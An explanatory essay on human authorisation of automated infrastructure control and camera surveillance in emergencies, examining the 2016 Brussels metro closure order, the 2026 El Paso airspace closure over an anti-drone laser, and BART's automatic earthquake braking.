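# Human authorisation of automated control of public infrastructure and surveillance during emergencies

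## What is automated in an emergency, and what it means to authorise it

Software now operates much of public infrastructure. Signalling computers brake trains, companies reroute fleets of driverless cars with one message, and police servers compare faces on camera feeds with pictures of wanted people. In an emergency such as an earthquake, a bomb threat or a shooting, these systems can act within seconds, before the officials in charge have reached one another. Laws and operating rules therefore often require a human decision at some point. An authorisation is such a decision, in which a person with the legal power to do so permits a stated action in a stated place for a stated time.

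Even simple automation, such as a flood gauge wired to a railway signal, raises the same question of authorisation as a neural network. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both fixed rules and artificial intelligence as automated decision-making.

### Stopping, excluding and finding

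Emergency actions of this sort fall into three kinds. The first stops or slows a service, such as by holding trains, cutting the speed on a line or switching off a mobile network. The second keeps people or vehicles out of an area, such as by closing a station or sending a driverless-car company an emergency geofencing message, which is an official's electronic order to keep its fleet outside a marked boundary. The third finds or follows a person by camera.

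Automated infrastructure control and automated surveillance differ in whom they affect and how far their effects can be undone. A halted train delays everyone on board, but they all know about the delay and the train can start again. A camera search singles out one person, or someone who looks like that person if the match is wrong, usually without their knowledge, and officers cannot unlearn where that person went. In practice, the two kinds overlap. Closing a station next to a demonstration stops a service and also keeps a crowd away. Similarly, PIARC's practitioners' guide, *Road Network Operations & Intelligent Transport Systems*, encourages road and bus control rooms to share their camera feeds so that staff can identify incidents, and a feed that shows a stalled bus also shows the people waiting for it.

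### From sensor to release

All these actions follow the same chain of steps. For example, a sensor detects smoke in a metro tunnel and sends an alert, a message that the system has detected a threat. A person or an automated system then assesses whether the smoke is real and serious, decides what to do, and issues a command to the signals. The trains brake, which is the execution of the command. The release is the later decision to end the measure and return to normal service.

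Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give engineers a model for deciding what to automate, which divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so describing a real system only as automated or not is too crude. In an emergency, release, such as letting stopped trains run again, needs to be treated as a separate stage, because software that was right to stop the trains may be unable to detect when the tunnel is clear.

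A person can stand at almost any link. A driver who smells smoke is a sensor. A control-room operator can assess, a manager can decide, a signaller can send the command, and the driver can be the one who brakes. Where the person stands matters, since errors at one link carry over to the next. In its guidance on guarding nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats the probability of detecting an intruder as a product:

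P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(assessment)

If a fence sensor detects 95 of every 100 intrusions and the operator recognises 80% of those alarms as real, the site detects 76 intrusions. Even a perfect sensor would raise that only to 80, because the operator would still miss one in five.

Several links failed in an accident on the Washington metro on 12 January 2015. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reports in *L’Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016) that a smoke detector near the fault went off at 3:04 p.m., but a loose wire kept the alert from reaching the control centre. Alerts from other detectors reached the centre, but staff had no procedure for responding to them. The metro had a written rule to stop all trains in both directions when smoke was reported. Instead, the controllers told the operator of a train full of passengers to look for the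 smoke, as they routinely did. At 3:15 another train, with about 380 people on board, stopped in heavy smoke. The investigators concluded that this train would not have been trapped if the controllers had followed their own rule at the first report. Having people with full power to act at the assessment and decision links did not keep the train out of the smoke.

A human presence alone is a weak guarantee of effective oversight. EDPS adopts four conditions for such oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to intervene, have the information needed to judge the system's output, be free to overrule it, and intend to reduce the risk. An operator who gets a name, a photograph and a green button, and whose supervisor dislikes delays, arguably fails two or three of these conditions.

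### How cameras find and follow people

Face matching is the best-known method. *Recent Advances in Video Analytics for Rail Network Surveillance* (Zhang, Aftab and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works at stations. The software locates the faces in each video frame, then finds landmarks such as the eyes and nose to line the faces up. It keeps a few good frames and drops the blurred ones. From these it computes a set of features, in effect a list of numbers, and compares them with the features of a stored set of pictures, called the watchlist. When the comparison happens as people walk past, it is called live facial recognition, or "real-time remote biometric identification" in EU law.

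Most people in a station are not on any watchlist, so the software must be able to return no match. It does this with a match threshold, which sets how alike two faces must be before an alert goes out. A false alert is one that identifies the wrong person or reports a threat that does not exist.

Number plates are easier to recognise because they are designed to be read. *National ANPR Service*, a British government privacy assessment, describes a camera that reads each passing plate and instantly checks it against records of vehicles of interest. Police officers can then stop the car. A match identifies the vehicle but does not establish who is driving.

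Following someone from one camera to the next requires a different technique, called re-identification. The cameras' views do not overlap, so the software loses the person when they leave one view and has to recognise them in another by their clothing, build or sometimes the way they walk. *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual training method. Engineers show a neural network two pictures of the same person and one of somebody else. They adjust the network until it produces similar lists of numbers for the two pictures of the same person and a distant list for the stranger. In use, the network measures the distance between the picture of the wanted person and every picture in the collection, and the nearest ones are the candidates. Some versions also take account of the time between two sightings, because a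 person needs time to get from one camera to another. Zhang and colleagues note that a search can also start from a written description instead of a picture.

It is less clear how far to trust this. The best methods score close to the maximum on the standard tests, but Asperti and colleagues also report that models tend to fit their training data too closely and perform poorly in new places and on people they were not trained on. A station during an evacuation, with smoke, odd lighting and people running, would probably count as a new place. People can also take off a coat, which may make them harder to recognise.

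Re-identification also matters for the law. Track, a product of the company Veritone, searches footage by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, reported that Track falls outside most of the laws meant to limit facial recognition because it does not rely on biometric data. Veritone demonstrated it on footage that included subway stations, according to an MIT Technology Review article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In the same article, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the tool raises many of the same privacy concerns as facial recognition. That seems right to me as far as the effect is concerned, because a person followed across six cameras is no better off if the software recognises their jacket instead of their face.

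### Four forms of authorisation

Under prior approval, the system may not act until a person approves the action. Suppose a gas sensor in a metro station sends an alert and the software drafts an order to close the station. The gates stay open until the duty manager confirms the order, even if the manager is away from the desk.

Under a standing authorisation, a person decides in advance how an automated system should respond to a type of event. For example, a railway's safety director might sign a rule in January that trains must cross a certain bridge at walking pace whenever the river gauge passes four metres. When the gauge passes that level one night in March, the trains slow down without the director's involvement. The director approved the rule without knowing about this particular event, so whether the response is appropriate depends on how well the rule's conditions fit the cases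 that occur.

With supervised automation, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, software in a road tunnel detects smoke and closes the tunnel by turning the entrance lights red. An operator checks the camera, sees only a lorry with a steaming radiator, and cancels the closure. If the operator had been looking at another screen, the tunnel would have stayed closed.

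Later approval lets an urgent action start immediately, but an authority must confirm or end it within a fixed time. For example, police looking for an abducted child might start a face search on station cameras, and a judge would have 24 hours to confirm it. If the judge doesn't sign, the search ends, but by then officers may have followed someone for most of a day, and ending the search cannot undo that.

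Operators can combine these forms within one measure. For instance, a standing authorisation might cover braking a train, while restarting it might need prior approval. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) advises matching the strictness of oversight to the risk, with formal, fail-safe oversight where the system is likely to endanger people's rights and lighter oversight elsewhere. On that view, a face search needs a stricter check than a speed limit. The choice of form also depends on the time available, because requiring prior approval when earthquake shaking is ten seconds away amounts to deciding not to act.

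### Two errors, and the danger of standing still

Any of these arrangements can fail by acting without need or by failing to act in time. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as with earthquake warnings. In *Earthquake Early Warning*, a US Geological Survey explainer, Wald (2019) writes that when a system sends alerts for weaker shaking, people get more alerts, many for tremors that cause no damage, but are less likely to miss the alert for a rare large earthquake. Alerting only for stronger shaking has the reverse effect.

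Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, conclude that users who can tolerate false alerts do best to set their alert threshold far below the level of shaking that causes damage. That tolerance matters because people can hurt themselves while reacting to a warning. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* uses records of indirect injuries during missile attacks in Israel to estimate the harm needless earthquake alerts would cause. Waiting for more certain data avoids some of those injuries but allows others that an earlier alert would have prevented.

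The IAEA discusses fitting two different sensors so that the alarm sounds only if both respond. This filters out many nuisance alarms, such as those caused by wind or animals, but it also makes the system less likely to detect a real intruder. If each sensor catches 90 per cent of intruders and their failures are independent, requiring both to respond catches only 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Sounding the alarm when either responds catches 99 per cent, but it also produces the nuisance alarms of both. Requiring a human to confirm an alert before anything happens has much the same effect as requiring a second sensor, but takes longer.

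Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. The IAEA gives simple examples, such as diverting rainwater away from a buried sensor. But these improvements have to be made in the months before an emergency. During the emergency, someone has to work with the existing threshold, and how sure they should be before acting depends on how much harm each error would do.

It is tempting to think that stopping costs little. Designers usually give an automated system a safe state, a condition it goes into when in doubt, and for vehicles this is often a standstill. Whether a standstill is safe depends on where it happens. Under European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), which covers safety in railway tunnels, a burning train should leave the tunnel whenever possible, or else may stop at a prepared rescue point. Even without a fire, the regulation treats an unplanned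 stop of more than ten minutes as a hazard of a kind: harmless in itself, but liable to end with passengers climbing out into the tunnel on their own. (Terrorism is outside the regulation's scope, so it does not settle what to do with a train when the threat may be at the next station.)

In the Washington accident, "stop all trains" was a good rule when smoke was first reported but useless a few minutes later. An early stop would have kept the train out of the smoke, but once the train was in it, standing still was dangerous. The train's operator asked to go back to the station, but the third rail lost power before the train could move, and station fans running in the wrong mode drew the smoke over it. The NTSB records that one passenger died and 91 people were injured.

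A vehicle stopped on the road can also block others. After a gunman killed three people in Austin on 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked the street in front of an ambulance, which had to find another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and that emergency officials did not think it had significantly hindered the response. Nobody had ordered the car to stop, so the case is not evidence against stop orders themselves, but it suggests that an order stopping every driverless car in a district could obstruct ambulances.

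### The legal tests

An official needs the legal right as well as the technical means to close a line or search a camera network. Judges and lawyers commonly test such a measure for legality, necessity and proportionality. It is legal if a law that people can read in advance gives this official the power to take it. It is necessary if it serves its purpose and no milder measure would. It is proportionate if its aim justifies the harm to rights and that harm is no greater than needed, so many legal systems treat necessity as part of proportionality. The EDPS's advice to fit oversight to risk concerns how closely to watch a system and does not address whether anyone may use it.

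An unattended bag on a platform shows how the tests apply. Closing the platform while an officer looks at the bag will probably pass. Closing the whole network will probably fail on necessity, unless there is reason to expect more bags. Checking every passenger's face against a watchlist needs a legal basis other than the power to close a platform.

Four rights come up most often. Stopping a service or closing an area affects freedom of movement. Cameras affect privacy when they identify people or record where they go. A closure restricts freedom of assembly, the right to gather and protest, when it keeps people from a demonstration, and cameras may also restrict it if people stay at home for fear of being recognised. Shutting down a telephone network affects the right to communicate, and people also use the network to call for help in an emergency.

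None of these rights is absolute, and a real emergency can justify limits that would otherwise be unlawful. The justification lasts only as long as the emergency. A closure that was necessary at ten in the morning may be unnecessary by noon without anyone noticing, so a careful authorisation sets a time at which the measure ends unless someone renews it.

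## Closing a network by order: the Brussels metro in 2016 and El Paso's airspace in 2026

On 22 March 2016 Belgium's interior minister decided to close the Brussels metro. Nineteen minutes later, when a suicide bomber attacked a train at Maelbeek station, the metro's operator had still not received the order. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas. The order took effect immediately, but the FAA had issued it during a dispute with the Pentagon and withdrew it the next morning.

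People, not software, made both decisions, but the same problems could have stalled an automated system that waits for authorisation. In Brussels, the authorisation existed but nobody delivered it in time. In El Paso, the authorities disagreed about whose authorisation counted.

### The morning of 22 March

*Rapport intermédiaire et provisoire sur le volet "Assistance et secours"* (Onkelinx, De Roover et al., 2016), the first report of Belgium's parliamentary inquiry into the attacks, reconstructs how officials made the decision and passed it on. Two bombs exploded in the departures hall of Brussels Airport at 07:58. At 08:45 OCAM, the body that assesses terrorist threats in Belgium, raised the threat level for the whole country to 4, the highest. Officials at first chose measures short of closure: more vigilance, access checks and extra police for public transport, the main international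 stations, the airports, the port of Antwerp and the nuclear plants.

Seven minutes later the interior minister, Jan Jambon, decided during a meeting at the government's Crisis Centre that the metro should close after all. He based the decision on a closer analysis of the situation and a shortage of police to guard a running network with 69 stations, hundreds of entrances and about 650,000 passengers a day.

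| Time | Event | Minutes from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 07:58 | Bombs explode at the airport | −54 |
| 08:45 | OCAM declares threat level 4; officials choose measures short of closure | −7 |
| 08:52 | The minister decides to close the metro | 0 |
| 09:06 | Federal police broadcast the decision by radio to police control rooms | +14 |
| 09:07 | Federal police email the decision to senior officers | +15 |
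| 09:11 | A bomb explodes on a train at Maelbeek | +19 |
| 09:12 | STIB, the metro operator, starts its own shutdown plan | +20 |
| 09:23 | The order reaches STIB | +31 |

The two attacks killed 32 people, not counting the three attackers, according to the Belgian House of Representatives' *Terrorist Attacks 22 March 2016* (2018), a summary of the inquiry's work. The summary gives the time of the metro bomb as 09:11 on one page and 09:10 on another, so the intervals are accurate to about a minute.

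STIB stopped its trains on its own authority. The company's prevention adviser, Eric Buslot, testified that the managing director made the decision within seconds of the explosion, according to The Brussels Times. The company's blackout plan halts all metro traffic and clears every train and station. STIB had already been closing the network for eleven minutes when the official order to do so arrived at 09:23. It had acted on a government request when there was more time, closing the network during the Brussels lockdown of November 2015 because the interior ministry asked it to.

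It is slightly unclear who formally gave the order. Onkelinx and colleagues attribute it to the minister in one passage and, in another, to the Crisis Centre's management cell, which makes decisions during a national emergency. But the cell takes charge only once the government declares the federal phase of the emergency plan, and according to the Belgian House of Representatives, that happened at 09:03, eleven minutes after the decision. On that timing, the minister gave the order himself, under his powers to keep public order. Nobody in the inquiry's account disputed that he could give it.

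### Why the order did not reach the operator

In May 2016, the headline of *Brussels police sent message warning of deadly metro attack* (Noack, 2016) gave a simple cause: the police had sent the warning to the wrong email address. CNN (2016) was more careful and blamed the email only "in part".

The police did send such an email, and they sent it to addresses in officers' own names instead of the addresses attached to their posts. But they sent it only as a back-up, to confirm the radio message of a minute earlier. It went to the police coordinating directors of six provinces and the heads of the airport, railway and shipping police, but not to STIB. If Jo Decuyper, the head of the Brussels railway police, had opened it the moment it arrived, he would have had four minutes to ring STIB before the bomb went off.

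The real problem was how the Crisis Centre passed on decisions. Onkelinx and colleagues describe a cascade, in which each minister was to inform the services under his or her control. The Centre did not contact those services itself. The metro belongs to the Brussels region, so the order should have gone through the region's mobility minister, who was not at the Crisis Centre that morning.

The police had a separate chain of command. By law, the interior minister could instruct the director-general of the administrative police, but could not instruct the railway police directly. The order would pass from the director-general to the director of the railway police and then to the head of the Brussels unit, who could contact STIB's security desk. On the day, Herbert Veyt, the director-general's representative at the Crisis Centre, gave the measures to a national contact point. Staff there prepared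 a message, and the duty desk broadcast it to ten police control rooms and telephoned each to check that it had arrived. The control rooms relayed it to local units, including the railway police.

This more or less worked for informing the police, but the confirmation calls went to control rooms, and nobody was responsible for confirming that STIB, which ran the trains, knew. Veyt's directorate understood the rules to mean that it informed only police services and that the region would inform STIB.

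Jambon's chief of staff rang the security adviser of the Brussels minister-president, the head of the regional government. The minister-president then rang Jambon to ask whether he had really decided to close the metro, and Jambon said yes. The calls could have revealed that nobody had told STIB, but the politicians apparently assumed that the federal police had.

They had little in writing that could have corrected them. STIB and the railway police had signed a cooperation protocol in October 2015, but it left particular kinds of operation to separate procedures, and nobody had written one for evacuating and closing the metro. The protocol provided for immediate contact about any incident that directly affected STIB's operations, but the inquiry could not tell whether a bomb at the airport counted. Several witnesses recalled a meeting after the November lockdown at which STIB, the police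 and the Crisis Centre had confirmed the cascade, but no minutes of it exist.

Poor radio contact may have slowed the last steps. The emergency services' network, ASTRID, was overloaded that day. Of 34,000 attempts to communicate, 8,000 failed, most of them because people used the system wrongly. Fox News reported that Decuyper told the inquiry that the network had worked badly and that he saw the email only later. A perfect radio network would have got the message to the railway police sooner, but they would still have had to ring STIB.

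### Whether closure should be automatic

A standing authorisation, such as a rule that the metro closes whenever OCAM declares level 4, could have removed the wait for a minister. Some railways already slow their trains automatically when they receive an earthquake warning. But an earthquake warning predicts shaking at a particular place within seconds, whereas a threat level covers a whole country and may stay in force for days.

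The inquiry rejected automatic closure largely for this reason. Onkelinx and colleagues argued that neither level 4 nor the federal phase should by itself empty the stations, because whether to close a station depends on how serious and how likely the danger is there. A rule tied to the national level would shut stations in towns with no sign of a threat. It would also have moved the closure only seven minutes earlier, from 08:52 to 08:45, and the order would still have had to reach STIB.

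Several officials had the power to close a station. A mayor can do so to keep order in public places. A provincial governor can do so within the province, so the governor of Flemish Brabant could have closed the station in Leuven but not the Brussels metro. The Brussels minister-president had the power for the capital. When several officials can act, each can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

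The inquiry therefore wanted the rules on closing any form of public transport to name the person who decides and to set out how the order is passed on without needless intermediaries. If the management cell could not agree, the prime minister or a delegate should be able to make a binding decision, which even ministers who had missed the meeting would have to carry out.

The inquiry proposed a small unit inside the Crisis Centre to deliver the orders, with members from the fire, medical and police services. The unit would tell the operator directly, check that the operator had acted, and follow up with anyone who had not. It would use email only as a last resort, and never send it only to personal addresses. The Centre's acting director had testified that following up on decisions was not the Centre's job and was not feasible. The inquiry responded by quoting the 1988 decree that created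 the Centre, which lists follow-up among its tasks.

The inquiry had struggled to establish who made which decisions and when. Staff had not kept the electronic log systematically, and they worked out only afterwards who had been in the room. So the inquiry asked for an automatic and complete record of decisions that would also show whether anyone had carried them out.

To speed up the decision, the inquiry endorsed a procedure from the national terrorism plan of May 2016. The director-general of the Crisis Centre and the federal prosecutor may make urgent decisions at once, and the management cell must confirm them within 24 hours. Approval after the fact suits a metro closure quite well, because if the cell disagrees, the trains start again after a day of disrupted travel.

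STIB changed its emergency plan on 24 May 2016, but the Crisis Centre would still not contact it directly. The centre would tell a senior regional official, who would then tell STIB. Jambon pointed out that the official could take on this task only after the Brussels government had delegated it. The inquiry published its call for direct communication that August, and the full House endorsed its recommendations in October 2017 by 127 votes to 5, with two abstentions.

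### Would a faster order have saved lives?

*Brussels attacks*, a commentary on the news site Bruxelles2, objects that the question relies on hindsight, because nobody knew that the metro was next. Terrorists had bombed buses in London and trains in Madrid, and had attacked cafés and a concert hall in Paris, so the same reasoning would have meant closing the buses, the railways and the shopping centres. Even with perfect efficiency, making the decision, passing it on and clearing the stations would have taken tens of minutes.

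A rough reading of the timeline suggests that the famous email was the least valuable of the missed chances. Had Decuyper read it at once, he would have gained four minutes before the bomb. Including STIB in the radio broadcast would have given it five minutes, and a telephone call from the Crisis Centre straight after the decision would have given it about eighteen.

Bruxelles2 is probably right that eighteen minutes is too short to empty 69 stations, but stopping the service is quicker. STIB began its shutdown within about a minute of the explosion, so after a call at 08:53 it could have been closing entrances and holding trains at platforms by 08:55. Fewer people would have been on the trains at 09:11. That might not have reduced the number of deaths, because the bomber could have set off the device in a crowd on the stairs or in the street outside. A hurried stop might also have left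 full trains in tunnels, which has its own dangers.

The longest delay was the 54 minutes between the airport bombs and the decision at 08:52, although CNN reported that Decuyper had heard of the airport attack by 08:03. Buslot could not tell the inquiry whether anyone had informed STIB's dispatchers of it. Early news of that attack might have helped STIB more than the formal instruction at 09:23, because the company had the power to stop its own trains and used it within a minute of learning of an attack on the metro.

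### El Paso, February 2026

The dispute in Texas was over a vehicle-mounted 20-kilowatt US Army laser for destroying small drones. The Pentagon wanted to use it against the drones that smugglers fly over the Mexican border. The laser was at Fort Bliss, an army base next to El Paso's airport. The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*, a digest of press coverage, reports the FAA's concern that a powerful laser can blind or distract a pilot, especially during take-off and landing.

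On 6 February the FAA's chief lawyer warned a Pentagon official in an internal email that using the laser without restricting flights could kill or permanently injure travellers, according to *Dentro de la debacle que llevó al cierre del espacio aéreo*, the Spanish version of a New York Times investigation by Demirjian, Kelly and colleagues. The two agencies had scheduled a safety discussion for 20 February. *Flights resume at El Paso airport as FAA lifts temporary closure order* (Dreier, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the FAA also told the Pentagon it needed 24 hours for a risk assessment and would otherwise have to close the airspace. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers then fired the laser, which was on loan from the Pentagon, before the FAA had finished its assessment.

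Late on Tuesday 10 February, the FAA ordered the airspace over El Paso closed up to 18,000 feet for ten days, citing "special security reasons". It also closed the airspace over more than 2,000 square miles of southern New Mexico. Moore (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers after unprecedented FAA flight restrictions disrupt El Paso region* that the order would have barred even military, medical and public safety flights. The FAA gave local governments no notice. It lifted the El Paso closure the next morning but kept the New Mexico restriction for several more days. Moore puts the duration of the El Paso closure at seven hours, Dreier at more than nine, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, at about eight.

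The closure of El Paso's airspace lasted only a few hours but did some harm. The city's mayor, Renard Johnson, said that medical evacuation flights diverted to Las Cruces, more than 40 miles away, and that surgical equipment never reached the city's hospitals. Langford, Birenbaum and Nguyen (2026), in *Texas U.S. Senator Ted Cruz reacts to brief FAA closure*, reported his account along with 14 cancelled and 13 delayed flights. None of the coverage mentions a death or injury.

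### What is on the record

In the first official explanation, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, wrote that the FAA and the military had acted against drones from a Mexican cartel and that "the threat has been neutralized". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, replied that Congress had heard something different. Cartel drones cross that border almost daily, so an ordinary incursion would hardly explain a ten-day closure.

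Unnamed officials gave the other explanations, which at first conflicted. An industry official told Langford and colleagues that the cause was military drones, which the Pentagon was flying from a base near the airport without telling the FAA where they were flying. An Associated Press story carried by HPPR, *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (2026), cited three people who said the cause was the laser. In KIOS's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), a National Public Radio report, one US official added that CBP had shot down an object it thought was a cartel drone, which now appeared to be a party balloon.

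A Pentagon official has since put the laser dispute on the public record by discussing it under questioning in the Senate. The evidence for the balloon is weaker because it came from anonymous sources, although several outlets reported it and later articles treat it as settled.

The administration also blamed the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford. In a statement that Moore quotes, it said he closed the airspace "without alerting White House, Pentagon, or Homeland Security officials". The messages that Demirjian and colleagues saw contradict this. On the Tuesday the FAA's lawyer notified 14 government employees of the plan, including senior defence officials and White House National Security Council staff. The recipients may not have read the notice in time, as the Brussels case shows can happen with an email, but that would be a different complaint from saying that the FAA had warned nobody.

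### Coordination or approval

The quarrel arose from the word "coordinate" in section 130i, the law that lets the Pentagon act against drones inside the United States. The law requires the Pentagon to "coordinate" with the FAA. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official seeking confirmation as its head of homeland defence, told senators on 26 February that this "does not require approval from the FAA". Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This was not a failure." He argued that the two agencies had exchanged technical data for 14 months and that the Pentagon had notified the FAA before the laser was fired.

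Senator Jack Reed disagreed, and thought a ten-day closure of such important airspace itself proved that coordination had failed. Senator Tim Kaine pointed to reports that the notice came only minutes before the shot. Duckworth (2026), a letter from another senator to three inspectors general, makes the stronger legal argument. The same statute requires a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on airspace before the Pentagon uses the power, and according to the FAA, the Pentagon had not handed over the data needed to complete one. If so, the Pentagon may not have needed the FAA's consent, but it did need to complete the assessment with the FAA first. The letter also quotes Bedford telling a closed briefing that El Paso "was not well coordinated".

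If Ditlevson's reading is correct, the FAA cannot veto the laser but still controls the airspace, so its one sure way to keep aircraft out of the beam is to ground them. That makes the closure easier to understand. Duffy defended it on those or similar terms. Insurance Journal's *Duffy Will Brief Congress Next Week on El Paso Shutdown* (2026) reported that he answered "No" when asked whether it had been a mistake.

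The size of the closure is harder to defend as necessary. A milder order would have covered only the hours and area in which the laser might fire and let urgent medical flights through by arrangement, and the FAA could have telephoned the hospitals. The FAA's best reply is that it could not draw a tight boundary around a weapon whose operators had not given it the data. But it knew El Paso had hospitals, and it did not need that data to call them.

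The FAA reopened the airspace under pressure from the White House and announced that there was no threat to commercial aviation, two months before it completed its safety assessment. Officials have not explained publicly whether the laser was still in use at that point or its operators had agreed to switch it off. If it was still in use, the FAA had no more evidence of safety on Wednesday morning than on Tuesday night. If the operators had agreed to switch it off, reopening made sense, but an agreement to leave it off for a day would have made the closure unnecessary.

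### After the closure

On the day Ditlevson assured senators that no such problem would happen again, news broke of a second incident. Soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, had used the same type of laser to shoot down a CBP drone, and the FAA closed more airspace.

In early March the agencies tested the weapon together at White Sands in New Mexico, where they fired it at the fuselage of a Boeing 767. Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026) reports the conclusions that the automatic shut-off reliably stops the laser from firing in unsafe conditions, and that the beam would not do catastrophic damage to an airliner even if the shut-off failed. On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon announced an agreement on its use.

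The shut-off lets software overrule a person, the reverse of the usual arrangement. After an operator presses the fire button, the software checks, among other things, that the laser points away from protected zones, that its subsystems are working and that it has locked on to a target. If any check fails, the laser does not fire. This is a sensible protection for passing aircraft, but none of the checks the manufacturer lists would distinguish a drone from a balloon, or a smuggler's drone from the border agency's own, and the February mistakes were of that kind. The software also cannot determine whether the FAA has agreed.

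According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement authorises use in advance under defined conditions, which should make emergency closures rarer. On this reading, the agencies replaced case-by-case disputes with a standing authorisation, and its quality depends on those conditions. Demirjian, in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*, notes that the FAA's statement did not make clear whether the beam is harmless to aircraft or whether safety depends on how crews use the weapon. Demirjian also reports an unnamed official's claim that the risk would be minimal even if the beam hit an aeroplane. If safety depends on the crews, someone has to keep checking that they follow the rules.

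The test results suggest that the danger in February was smaller than the FAA had feared, but they don't show that the agency was wrong to worry, since nobody had run the tests by then. The laser entered regular border operations on 24 August and had brought down 11 drones by early September, according to WBAP's *Lasers, Not Missiles* (2026).

No inquiry has yet reported on the El Paso closure as one did on Brussels. In March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the transport, defence and homeland security departments for a joint investigation. In June, Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico congressman, was still seeking a law requiring the Pentagon to report on its coordination with the other agencies, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026). That month the Pentagon's inspector general announced an *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW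 Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (DoD OIG, 2026), but whether anti-drone systems work together is a broader subject than who closed the airport and why.

### Two failures that need different repairs

Brussels and El Paso had different faults, and an organisation that has fixed one may still have the other. The Belgian remedy, a direct line to the operator and a check that it has acted, would not have helped in El Paso, where the closure reached pilots and airlines within minutes and took effect. A clearer statute would not have helped in Brussels, where no one contested the minister's power.

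The more useful Belgian idea for a conflict between authorities is the tie-breaker, a named person who makes a binding decision when the others cannot agree. In El Paso, the White House in effect took this role, but only after the airport had closed. However, a tie-breaker with political power can overrule a safety regulator that is right, and in February the White House pressed for reopening before anyone had tested the laser against an aircraft.

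A rule for what happens while the authorities disagree would reduce that risk. The laser could stay off for a fixed period while the FAA completes its assessment, and the tie-breaker would then use that assessment to decide. The Pentagon could fairly object that a drone carrying explosives might arrive during that period, so the rule would need an exception for an attack under way. But the FAA had reportedly asked for 24 hours, and smugglers' drones had been crossing that stretch of border almost every day. Another day of those crossings would probably have done less harm than the closure did.

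## Trains that slow without asking: earthquake warnings on San Francisco's BART

Trains on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the commuter railway of San Francisco, Oakland and their suburbs, brake for an earthquake without waiting for an order, because BART approved this response in advance. Since August 2012, its computers have applied this standing authorisation to warnings from distant seismometers. In Brussels, by contrast, the order to close the metro took 31 minutes to reach the company that ran the trains.

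### From the first wave to the brakes

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The P-wave travels faster and rarely does damage, and the S-wave brings the strong shaking. Electronic signals travel much faster than either, so a signal from a seismometer near the source can reach places further away before the strong shaking does.

ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) manages for California, Oregon and Washington, uses this head start. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system is fully automated and needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 kilometres apart, to trigger an alert. The software estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, then uses them to estimate how hard the ground will shake in each place. This takes a few seconds. When a magnitude 4.6 earthquake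 struck near Boulder Creek, south of San Francisco, in April 2026, the first message went out 4.9 seconds after it began, according to *California Earthquake Early Warning Advisory Board Meeting* (2026), slides from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

Such quick estimates can be badly wrong. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, a study of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, found that the first estimate took 15 seconds and was magnitude 5.6. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake releases more than 100 times as much energy as a magnitude 5.6. In June 2026, the software overestimated the size of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, in Northern California, and phones sounded alerts in Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*).

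BART decides for itself how to use the data. Its *Earthquake Safety* describes two servers that receive shaking data every second from more than a hundred seismic stations in Northern California. The servers calculate the earthquake's intensity and signal trains to slow to 27 mph if it is above IV on the Modified Mercalli scale. Unlike magnitude, which measures an earthquake's size at its source, intensity measures how hard the ground shakes at a given place. Intensity IV is light shaking that rattles dishes and windows, well below the level that wrecks buildings.

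The trains use their ordinary service brakes. KTVU's *BART train slows during earthquake warning system test* reported no sudden stops on a test ride with politicians and scientists aboard.

### The bell and the supervisor

Before 2011, sensors along BART's tracks rang a bell in the control centre when the ground shook hard enough, and a supervisor decided whether to radio the train operators to order an emergency stop. BART described two changes in a September 2012 news release. In 2011 it connected the sensors to the trains' service brakes, which removed the wait for the supervisor but worked only once the shaking had reached the railway. A year later it added data from seismometers across Northern California, which could start the braking earlier.

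BART's manager of computer systems engineering, Kevin Copley, said that the trains would now brake "without anybody having to think". The change also made the first response milder. The supervisor used to choose between an emergency stop and doing nothing. Now the software slows the trains, and the supervisor still decides whether to stop them. Slowing a train requires less certainty than an emergency stop, which probably made it easier to automate the first step.

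### The time budget

BART says a train needs 20 seconds to slow from 70 mph to 27 mph. The longest warning is about 50 seconds, for earthquakes at or beyond the edge of the monitored region. Earthquakes centred within BART's own area come with no warning.

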